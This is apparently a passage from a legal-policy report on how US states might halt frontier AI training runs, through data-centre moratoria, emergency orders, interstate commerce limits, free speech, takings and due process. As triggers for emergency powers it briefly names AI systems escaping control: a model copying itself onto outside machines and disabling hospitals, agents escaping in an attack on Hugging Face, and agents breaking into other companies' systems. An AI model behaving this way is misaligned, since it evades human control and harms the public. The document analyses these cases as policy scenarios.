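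Hochul's order would affect any project that still needed discretionary permits from the state's environmental department, even if it was already partly approved, according to one of her staff in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The state had 30 applications pending. By late October, at least 15 other states were considering a ban or pause, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

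Local governments have also restricted data centres. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year after residents objected to one planned near the city's drinking-water wells. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Opponents of statewide moratoria argue that such decisions belong with local officials, who know the site and answer to its neighbours. This argument is reasonable for noise but poor for a dangerous model, which could harm people far from where it was trained.

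California has regulated data centres without imposing a pause. On 21 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed seven bills, most of which take effect in January 2027. They require data centres to report their energy and water use, and direct the utility commission to stop operators from shifting costs onto other customers. One bill also limits the exemptions that let projects skip environmental review, but creates a faster review for projects that qualify (Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026)).

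None of these state measures depends on whether AI is safe. By contrast, a federal proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would prohibit "AI data centers" until the country has national safeguards (Ryan, 2026, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). A state legislature could copy that condition, but it would then have to defend the law as a regulation of AI, which brings a risk of preemption.

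### Why refusing permits is a blunt way to stop training

Power thresholds don't reliably identify the data centres that can carry out training runs above a compute threshold. If each chip in the earlier 50,000-chip example draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the cluster needs 70 MW. That is below ERCOT's 75 MW threshold, yet the cluster can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. A cluster with half as many chips would need 35 MW, so Hochul's order wouldn't cover it either, and it would finish the same run in 116 days. Both pauses would apply to a 200 MW data centre that stores photographs and never trains a model.

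Developers can also use the same data centre to train models one month and run them for customers the next. A developer that can't open a new site can train on chips it already uses to serve customers, though their service would be slower. If officials cut power to a working site, they would shut down its chatbots along with its training runs, and perhaps cut off a hospital's access to records stored there.

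Operators can bypass the grid. *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal note on the Texas pause, suggests that developers in a hurry consider starting up without an ERCOT connection. *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (Mondaq, 2026) summarises an article in which the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive describe off-grid projects and gas pipelines as ways to avoid the grid-connection queue. But gas turbines need air permits, so for the eight weeks in the autumn when both Texas pauses were in force, the state was restricting the grid and the main alternative to it.

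States have the least power over finished projects. In California, a developer has a vested right to complete a building once it has done substantial work and taken on substantial liabilities in good-faith reliance on a permit. Texas protects projects earlier, generally holding them to the local rules in force when the developer first applied for a permit. A state can sometimes close a finished site for safety reasons, but it may have to pay compensation.

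A long moratorium could still slow AI development. If future models need far larger clusters than existing ones, a state that blocks construction today may delay training runs planned for 2028 or 2029. The state would not know which of those runs were dangerous, and companies could build in another state.

### What Washington controls

The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and gives the states exclusive jurisdiction over the terms of retail sales, as JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* explains. A data centre that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer. But a very large one may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, which gives the federal government an argument for controlling the connection.

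The Energy Secretary pressed that argument in October 2025, when he directed FERC to consider rules for connecting users above 20 MW to the interstate system. State regulators objected. FERC had never claimed jurisdiction over retail connections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large users, but the law firm White & Case reports that FERC expressly declined to assert new jurisdiction over those users' connections.

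All six operators have since proposed new rules on matters such as deposits, upgrade costs and curtailment. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (1 December 2026) finds no single national approach in them and says that FERC is leaving retail service, siting and rates to the states. In October, FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to curtail large users that had not brought generation to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

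For now, federal electricity law leaves states considerable room to refuse a retail connection. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws calls for a preemption statute that would exempt most data-centre rules. If FERC later takes over direct connections to the transmission system, state commissions could lose their say over the largest sites. Texas would probably keep more control than other states, because ERCOT's grid is largely separate and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

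### What a governor can order in an emergency

California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency in conditions of disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property within the state". The statute lists causes such as fire, epidemic and cyberterrorism, then adds "other conditions". The conditions must be, or be likely to become, too big for any single city or county to handle. The governor must also either receive a request from local officials or find that local authority is inadequate.

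Once the emergency begins, the governor can use all the state's police power in the affected area and issue orders with the force of law. These powers are broad enough to cover an order to save a checkpoint and stop a training run. Disobeying an order is a misdemeanour, with up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of jail seriously. The governor may also commandeer private property, provided the state pays its reasonable value.

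A model that had copied itself onto outside machines and was disabling hospitals in several counties would clearly qualify as an emergency. It might not count as cyberterrorism if no human intended the attack, but "other conditions" would cover it. It is much more doubtful that the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify. It hit one company and was over before OpenAI knew about it, so a governor would have had to point to a continuing danger that more agents would escape.

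The hardest case is the earlier day-29 test, which shows partway through a run that a model can help make a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt, but "peril" can exist before harm occurs. Newsom proclaimed an emergency over bird flu in December 2024, although health officials had found no spread between people in California. He could argue that no city could contain a stolen or escaped model. The company would reply that a file on its own secure servers isn't yet a disaster, and a court could side with either. The governor would also have to learn of the test result in time, and SB 53 does not require the company to report such a test promptly.

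A state of emergency in California has no fixed end date. The governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it at any time by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. The COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

The Texas Disaster Act covers an "imminent threat" of severe damage or loss of life from any natural or man-made cause. This wording suits the day-29 case better than California's does. Governor Greg Abbott used the act to close bars in June 2020. A declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can renew it. The legislature can end it only by passing a law, and it meets every other year unless the governor calls a special session.

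### How courts and legislatures cut these powers back

The pandemic led to a series of challenges to emergency orders. In May 2020, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held by 4 votes to 3 in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* that an order telling people to stay at home and closing non-essential businesses was unenforceable. Andrea Palm, the head of the state's health department, had issued the order. A statute let the department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases", but the court found that the order went beyond what the statute allowed. It also found that the order amounted to a general rule, and that Palm had not followed the rulemaking procedure, which gives the legislature a chance to object.

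*Palm* concerned an agency's powers, not the governor's. An agency order banning every training run above 10^26 operations would look like a general rule and could fail for the same reason as the order in *Palm*. An order to one company about one run would be easier to defend, though the agency would still need a statute that covered AI.

In October 2020, however, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency statute because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power with no time limit. A California appeals court upheld that state's Emergency Services Act in 2021. It held that the governor may issue orders that work like legislation, partly because the act requires him to end the emergency promptly and also lets the legislature end it. An order to stop a training run would therefore start from a stronger legal position in California than in many other states.

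Time limits may matter more than these disputes over delegation. A state of emergency declared by Wisconsin's governor lasts 60 days unless the legislature extends it, and in 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could not get around the limit by declaring new emergencies over the same cause. Pennsylvania's voters cut their governor's limit to 21 days that year. A developer under a 21-day order could keep its checkpoint and resume training when the order expired. To halt training for longer, the governor would have to persuade the legislature to extend the emergency, or the attorney general would have to win an injunction before it expired.

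## Interstate commerce and training outside the state

Permits and emergency orders apply to land, power lines and people inside one state, but a training run often involves several states. For example, engineers at a San Francisco developer might start and steer a run on a cluster in Texas, to train a model that the company will sell in every state. If any one state tries to stop the run, the developer will object that the state is making rules for the other forty-nine. Its main legal argument will rest on the Dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated.

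### Discrimination, outside control and excessive burden

At its core, the rule forbids states from protecting their own businesses against out-of-state competitors. In the 1930s, New York banned the sale of milk from other states if the dealer had paid the farmer less than New York's minimum price, which removed the price advantage of out-of-state farmers with lower costs. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the ban in 1935. A statute that banned large training runs but exempted companies with headquarters in the state would probably fail too. Few legislatures discriminate so openly, and Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network, predicts that challenges to state AI laws will rely on the other two parts of the rule.

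In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer suppliers affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than those they charged in neighbouring states. A supplier that had committed to a Connecticut price could not freely cut its price in Massachusetts. The Court wrote that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders. Lawyers long treated this as a flat prohibition, and on that reading a California ban on a Texas training run seems very unlikely to survive a court challenge.

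Courts can also strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if it burdens interstate commerce too much. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, which would have forced the grower to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court held that the burden on interstate commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. The word "clearly" favours the states, which usually win under this test.

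### What the pork case changed

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court greatly narrowed the rule on outside control and left the burden test in place but unsettled. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, even if the farm was in another state. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 per cent and require at least $290 million of new investment.

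All nine justices rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch read *Healy* and the milk case as about price laws that deprived out-of-state firms of their competitive advantages. He also pointed out that many ordinary state laws, from income tax to libel, change what people do in other states.

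The Court left some limits on states' reach. It distinguished an earlier case in which four justices had voted against an Illinois law that directly regulated share deals outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. It suggested that such a law might breach the constitutional limits on a state's territorial authority rather than the Commerce Clause. It also repeated that a state cannot prosecute another state's citizen for acts elsewhere that neither caused nor were intended to cause harm within the state. A Texas training run that seriously endangers Californians is different, though California would have to show that the danger is real.

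Lower courts still disagree about how much of *Healy* still applies. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices at which drug makers sold to wholesalers outside the state. According to the Civitas Institute, a few circuits apply the rule against controlling out-of-state commerce only to price laws, and a training halt does not set a price.

On burden, the justices split four ways:

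| Justices | Could a judge weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Barrett | No | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case to the lower court |

Six justices thought judges could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial. The producers lost because only four justices held both views.

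A developer challenging a training halt would need one more vote, and Barrett's may be the easiest to win. She objected that a court cannot weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objection to animal cruelty. But the benefits of a safety law are mainly deaths and damage avoided, and governments routinely assign dollar values to those. A halt meant to prevent a disaster could therefore be more vulnerable under this balancing test than an animal cruelty law, even though its purpose is much more urgent.

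### California and the engineers

If California passed Action A, a ban on training runs inside the state, the ban would not apply to the Texas cluster. To cover that cluster, the legislature would have to forbid people in California from directing a run above the threshold, wherever the chips were.

California would argue that this rule regulates conduct in San Francisco. The Arnold & Porter lawyers accept that a state's legal position is fairly strong when it regulates conduct within its borders, even if the law changes behaviour elsewhere. The California Supreme Court took a similar view in 1999, when it let investors who had bought shares in other states sue under California's securities law over alleged market manipulation in California.

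The developer would reply that the keystrokes are incidental and that California is really targeting computation in Texas. It could cite a 2015 Ninth Circuit ruling on a California law that gave artists a royalty when their work was resold. The court struck down the law as applied to Californians' sales in other states, because a seller's residence in California did not entitle the state to regulate a sale in New York. The memo cites the same case when it warns that having employees in a state may not justify that state's regulation of a company's AI work elsewhere if the work has little effect in the state.

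The art ruling relied on the broad version of *Healy* that the Court has since rejected. A dangerous model trained elsewhere could also harm Californians, whereas reselling a sculpture in New York does not. California therefore has a respectable argument, but the burden test would still be an obstacle. A halt would deprive users in every state of the new model, and the test weighs that loss against local benefits. Roughly one American in nine lives in California, so a judge might count the whole country's losses but only about a ninth of the lives saved. California could answer that an engineered epidemic in Los Angeles alone would outweigh a few months' delay.

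Another problem for a suit under existing law (action C) is that California courts presume state statutes don't apply outside California. In 2011 the state Supreme Court refused to apply the unfair competition law to claims over unpaid overtime that non-residents worked for Oracle in other states, even though Oracle made its pay decisions in California. The attorney general would need to show that the unfair practice itself took place in California, such as a decision by managers in San Francisco to switch off a safeguard.

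Even if California won, the developer could transfer control of the training run to engineers in Austin. An order against the company would prevent this more reliably than a statute regulating people working in California.

### Texas and the cluster

Texas has a much easier case because the chips, the building and the electricity are all in the state. The Court in *Ross* reaffirmed a state's usual power over people and property in its own territory. Even Kavanaugh, who thought California had overreached, wrote that each state may regulate production within its borders as it sees fit.

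The developer could still invoke the burden test, since *Pike* also concerned goods produced in the state that tried to regulate them. But Arizona wanted to keep packing work in the state, whereas a Texas halt would drive work away, so it would be hard to call the halt protectionist.

Texas could not discriminate against outsiders by stopping clusters that serve customers elsewhere while sparing identical ones that serve Texans. In 1982 the Supreme Court barred New Hampshire from reserving its cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents, and a state that reserved computing power for its residents would probably lose in court too.

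A developer might also compare its cluster to a railway, because the Court has been stricter with state rules that slow the movement of goods, such as a 1950s Illinois law that required an unusual mudguard on lorries. The comparison is weak for a cluster in the middle of a training run, which serves no customers and looks more like a factory. It fits better for a data centre that answers requests from all over the country, which in some sense carries interstate traffic.

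### New York and the finished model

New York has neither the engineers nor the chips, but it can control its own market. A ban on selling models trained without specified safeguards would closely resemble California's pork law, which also banned sales within the state because of how the product was made elsewhere.

The developer's best reply is that a model is harder to tailor to one state than pork is. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a pig farmer can build new pens for the California market, but no laboratory can afford a separate training run for each state. Any change made to satisfy New York therefore changes the model that people in every other state get.

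Kavanaugh, in the minority, said much the same about pork. He thought it practically impossible to track each pig by its final market and ruinous for many farmers to leave California, which buys 13 per cent of the country's pork. Gorsuch, writing for four justices, said that producers could change all their farms, separate their products or leave the market. He did not count it as a burden on interstate commerce if some customers moved from one out-of-state supplier to another. On this reasoning, New York may favour careful developers over careless ones.

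Leaving New York is also easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers. It can block New Yorkers by internet address and billing details without retraining the model. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. Some New Yorkers would disguise their location, so a sensible statute would require only reasonable efforts to block them.

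The developer of an open-weight model cannot avoid New York's law by staying out of the state, because someone else may build a service on the model and offer it there. Chief Justice Roberts objected most strongly to laws that force compliance even on producers who do not want to sell in the state. New York could reduce the risk of this objection by holding the company that offers the service there responsible instead of the original developer.

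A New York ban on selling the model would not stop the training run in Texas. The developer might decide that the safeguards would cost less than losing its New York revenue, but it could also finish training and sell the model everywhere else. Only about 6 per cent of Americans live in New York, so a rule shared with California and Illinois would put much more pressure on the developer.

### Florida and an order that crosses state lines

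In its pending motion against OpenAI, Florida asks one of its own judges to stop work that takes place outside the state. The judge would first need personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A plaintiff can bring almost any claim against a company in a state where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters. In other states, the claim must arise from or relate to what the company does there.

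In 2017 the US Supreme Court held that a California court could not hear claims against a drug maker by people from other states who had not bought or taken the drug in California, even though the company sold it widely there. In 2021 the Court let Montana and Minnesota courts hear suits against Ford over crashes in those states, even though Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere. Both cases help Florida if it claims that an existing chatbot harmed Floridians. A claim about an unreleased model in Texas has a much weaker link to Florida. Florida could say that the company plans to sell the model to Floridians, or that an escaped model would harm them, but the developer could reasonably answer that neither has happened.

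A state can sometimes get around this limit by requiring companies to consent to its courts' jurisdiction when they register to do business there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld such a Pennsylvania law against a due process challenge, though Justice Alito suggested it might violate the Dormant Commerce Clause. Florida's registration law had no such requirement when a federal appeals court examined it in 2018.

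If the judge has jurisdiction over the company, the location of the chips is less of an obstacle, because an injunction binds a person and courts have long ordered people to do or stop doing things in other places. It is less clear whether Florida's law can govern the conduct. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. That case concerned damages, but an order stopping a lawful training run in Texas would interfere even more directly. The Court also mentioned due process and the Full Faith and Credit Clause in *Ross* as limits on a state's reach. A cautious judge might forbid the company to release the model in Florida but allow the training to continue.

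The Full Faith and Credit Clause generally requires states to honour each other's final judgments. A temporary injunction from a Florida court is not final, so Texas courts would usually be free to ignore it. Even a permanent injunction would not oblige Texas officials to cut the cluster's power. In 1998, the Supreme Court held that a Michigan injunction barring a former General Motors engineer from testifying did not stop him from testifying in a Missouri lawsuit brought by other people. Florida could still fine the developer for contempt and collect the money from its property in Florida, which a company with millions of customers there would find hard to ignore.

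California's courts are in a much better position because the developer is headquartered in San Francisco. A judge there has jurisdiction over the company for almost any claim and could jail its executives, who are nearby, for contempt. An attorney general who wants to stop training in another state would do best to sue where the company is based.

### The industry's case and the replies

The fullest published case against state frontier laws comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses such as fraud. One of their main targets is the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. They say its costs would fall largely outside New York, while its paperwork would do little for New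 Yorkers' safety. They also argue that AI developers lack the choices that helped the pork law survive in court, because open-source developers cannot keep a model out of one state and companies that offer a model free have no price to raise.

Other critics also argue that state AI laws are a problem for democracy. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* objects that companies outside a state have no voice in the politics that produces its rules. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also rejects comparisons between AI and pork.

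The point about open models is strong, for the reason Roberts gave, but the rest of the argument is now weak. The three state laws now have revenue thresholds that largely spare the start-ups Perault and Ramaswamy worry about. Free chatbots usually have paid versions whose prices can rise. Perault and Ramaswamy are also inconsistent about benefits, since they claim that the RAISE bill contained no provision strengthening protection against unsafe AI but then complain that it could block the release of a dangerous model.

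The claim that developers would need fifty training runs is also exaggerated. One run that meets the strictest state's rules satisfies the others unless two states make incompatible demands, and the three existing laws are close copies of each other. A far better argument against a halt is that a training run can't be divided by state. A developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country, but if California stops the run, nobody in any state gets the model.

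Recent case law favours the states. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), which is critical of such laws, concedes that judges have retreated from policing them. The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* reviewed state clean-energy laws after *Ross* and found that no court had struck one down on the burden test alone. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* says President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is at odds with how the doctrine has evolved.

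In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent material online, partly because website owners could not tell where their visitors were. Technology has since changed that argument, because companies can now usually find out.

The industry also has trouble proving its numbers. Even a16z argues, in *The Evidence Gap*, that courts cannot rigorously weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws unless they change their methods. The challenger has to prove that a law's burden on interstate commerce is excessive, so missing evidence helps the state. Federal agencies may supply some of that evidence. xAI has already brought an interstate commerce claim against Colorado.

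### Which action is safest

Action D, refusing a data centre its permit or electricity, is the safest of the four actions under the Dormant Commerce Clause. It concerns one site inside the state and benefits people nearby, for example through less noise and a more reliable grid. The developer can build elsewhere, so the refusal does not control conduct in another state. Officials mainly need to avoid favouring local companies.

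Action A is nearly as safe if the ban covers only training inside the state, as Texas's would. It becomes much riskier if the state extends the ban to clusters outside its borders on the grounds that the developer has staff or customers in the state. Action B is less vulnerable to legal challenge than a ban with similar reach, because being able to stop a run places very little burden on a developer.

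Action C is the most vulnerable to legal challenge when the training takes place outside the state, because the state must justify both the court's power over the company and its law's reach into another state. Suing in the developer's home state largely resolves the question of the court's power, but not whether the law can reach training in another state.

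## Free speech, property and fair procedure

The Dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states. A developer's other main constitutional defences are free speech, compensation for lost property and fair procedure, which it could also raise against a federal halt. These defences would probably fail against a short halt based on good evidence of physical danger. They are more likely to succeed if the halt is open-ended, is imposed without a hearing or depends on what the model might output.

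### Whether training is speech

The developer would begin with cases about computer code. In the 1990s, the federal government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the program's source code, the version programmers read and write, was protected expression. It struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never decided it, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

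*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives the developer a broader argument. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Supreme Court struck down the law and wrote that creating and distributing information is speech. A training run turns a collection of text into a new file, so the developer could argue that training creates information too. In 1983, the Court also struck down Minnesota's tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The developer could argue that a limit on computation likewise restricts speech by restricting its raw materials.

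Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. It probably doesn't protect the parameters, which instruct a machine and can't be read as an argument. A training halt would fit this distinction well, because engineers could still publish and discuss their code even though they couldn't run it on 50,000 chips.

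The state would reply that training is conduct, and that it regulates training because of its physical dangers. The leading case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a man who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that the government may restrict conduct that includes expression if the restriction meets four conditions:

- It is within the government's power.
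- It furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
- It burdens speech no more than is essential to that interest.

A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations should meet the first three parts of the test. The police power covers public safety, preventing mass casualties is an important interest, and the threshold is based on the amount of computation, regardless of the ideas involved. The fourth part is harder to meet because a flat ban would also stop harmless runs, and the developer would argue that tests and safeguards could achieve the same safety. But this test does not require the state to choose the least restrictive option.

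An even better precedent for the state is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had used a nuisance law to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. A state could make the same argument if it stopped a training run because the run's AI agents kept breaking into other companies' systems.

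This argument applies less clearly to the day-29 test, in which a half-trained model gives expert help with a biological weapon, because the danger there is in the text the model produces. Mark and Scher think a court might treat safety tests of a model's text as content-based regulation, which must survive strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and governments usually lose under that standard.

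Mark and Scher's best counterexample is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts through the law, without requiring proof that they planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher argue that helping to spread biological weapons is a similar danger, whereas some courts may find the loss of control over an AI system too abstract. A state can therefore cite a more familiar danger in the biological case, but its First Amendment argument is simpler in the escape case.

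### What *Moody* and the chatbot rulings add

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws on social media, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Barrett wrote separately that this might not be true if a company left those decisions to an AI system, because a human might not have chosen what to express.

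Judge Anne Conway found Barrett's opinion instructive in a lawsuit against Character Technologies by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to the company's chatbot. In May 2025 she rejected the company's request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. But Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

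Legal opinion is divided on whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Salib (2024), in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, argues that they fall into categories of speech that receive less protection. The digital rights group EFF (2025) responds that outputs can reflect the choices of a chatbot's creators and users. EFF warns that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

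These arguments apply to training only indirectly. Early in a run, the model mostly learns to predict text, and nobody chooses a message for it to express. Later, engineers train it to take a certain tone, refuse some requests and handle political topics in a particular way. Those decisions look much more like the editorial choices in *Moody*. The developer's speech defence is therefore stronger late in a run, when tests and escapes may also give the state its best evidence of danger.

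Users' right to receive information is a weak objection to a short halt to training, because existing models would stay on sale. It would be a stronger objection to a permanent ban. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, let alone a training run.

### Why disclosure laws face a separate problem

A mild transparency law may face a more direct First Amendment challenge than a ban on training, because it requires a company to publish information, while a ban does not compel anyone to speak.

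*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for judging such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if their cases failed, but did not mention that they might still owe litigation costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

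*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) showed the limits of the lenient standard. California required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on politically charged subjects. But it suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies.

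On 9 November 2026, the same court drew a similar distinction in a case about California's climate laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the court allowed the state to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court found that the state probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk, because these would require subjective predictions about a contested issue.

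Under these rulings, SB 53's incident reports and published frameworks look fairly safe from legal challenge, while its summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. Without those summaries, a state would have less evidence to justify a halt, but it would keep any legal power it has to order one.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main test case for AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law does not require developers to publish the data or the model's parameters.

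xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had used certain medical data.

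Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction required a likelihood of winning.

The property claim failed at this stage because xAI had not shown what was special about its data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that any summary would reveal valuable secrets.

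xAI appealed. Its brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited the climate ruling and another that upheld a disclosure law on drug prices. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

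A win for xAI would threaten other disclosure laws but would have little bearing on a training halt. The twelve topics concern what a company must publish, and Bernal saw no sign that California meant to censor models based on their data.

### When a state must pay for an idle cluster

The Fifth Amendment, which applies to the states through the Fourteenth, bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. But as long as the owner can sue for compensation, a court will normally award money and leave the regulation in place, so a takings claim could make a halt expensive for the government without ending it.

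In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners demanded compensation after a planning agency halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court refused to treat every temporary ban as a taking, though it said that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Judges must instead weigh the economic impact on the owner, the interference with reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from *Penn Central* (1978), where New York City had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal.

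Suppose, for round numbers, that the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would rent for $2 per chip per hour and cost $2.5 billion to build. Leaving it idle would cost $2.4 million a day, or $72 million for a 30-day halt. That is only about 3 per cent of the cluster's cost, and owners have lost *Penn Central* claims over far larger proportional losses. A halt as long as the one at Lake Tahoe would cost about $2.3 billion if the chips did no other work.

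The developer can also point out that, although the Court reasoned in *Tahoe-Sierra* that land recovers its value when a ban ends, a three-year-old chip has lost much of its value for good. The state can answer that during a training halt the company could still use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models, or rent them to somebody else, so its loss would probably be much smaller than if they sat idle.

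In *Lucas* (1992), a case about two South Carolina beach lots, the Supreme Court held that a state must generally pay the owner if a regulation destroys all of a property's economic value. The Court excepted uses that nuisance or property law already prohibited, because the owner never had a right to them. It also said that owners of personal property, such as goods for sale, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. An AI training cluster is closer to personal property than a beach lot is.

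The nuisance exception helps the state most with action C. If a judge finds that a training run is a public nuisance, the state should not have to pay for stopping it. To use the exception for action A, a legislature would have to show that a court could have stopped large runs under existing law, not merely declare them harmful. The dispute among experts makes that difficult.

The closest case to an emergency halt of AI training is probably one from New Jersey, where the town of Palmyra closed a flea market for about five months because of unexploded artillery shells on the site. In 2013 the Third Circuit held that the town owed the owner no compensation because it had acted to protect the public. A developer would say that the town was responding to shells that were actually there, while the danger of a half-trained model is a prediction.

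### Notice, a hearing and stopping first

The Fourteenth Amendment also bars a state from taking away liberty or property without due process. When a state makes a decision about one company, it must usually give the company notice of its reasons and a chance to answer them before an impartial official. A legislature does not have to give each developer a hearing before passing a general law such as action A.

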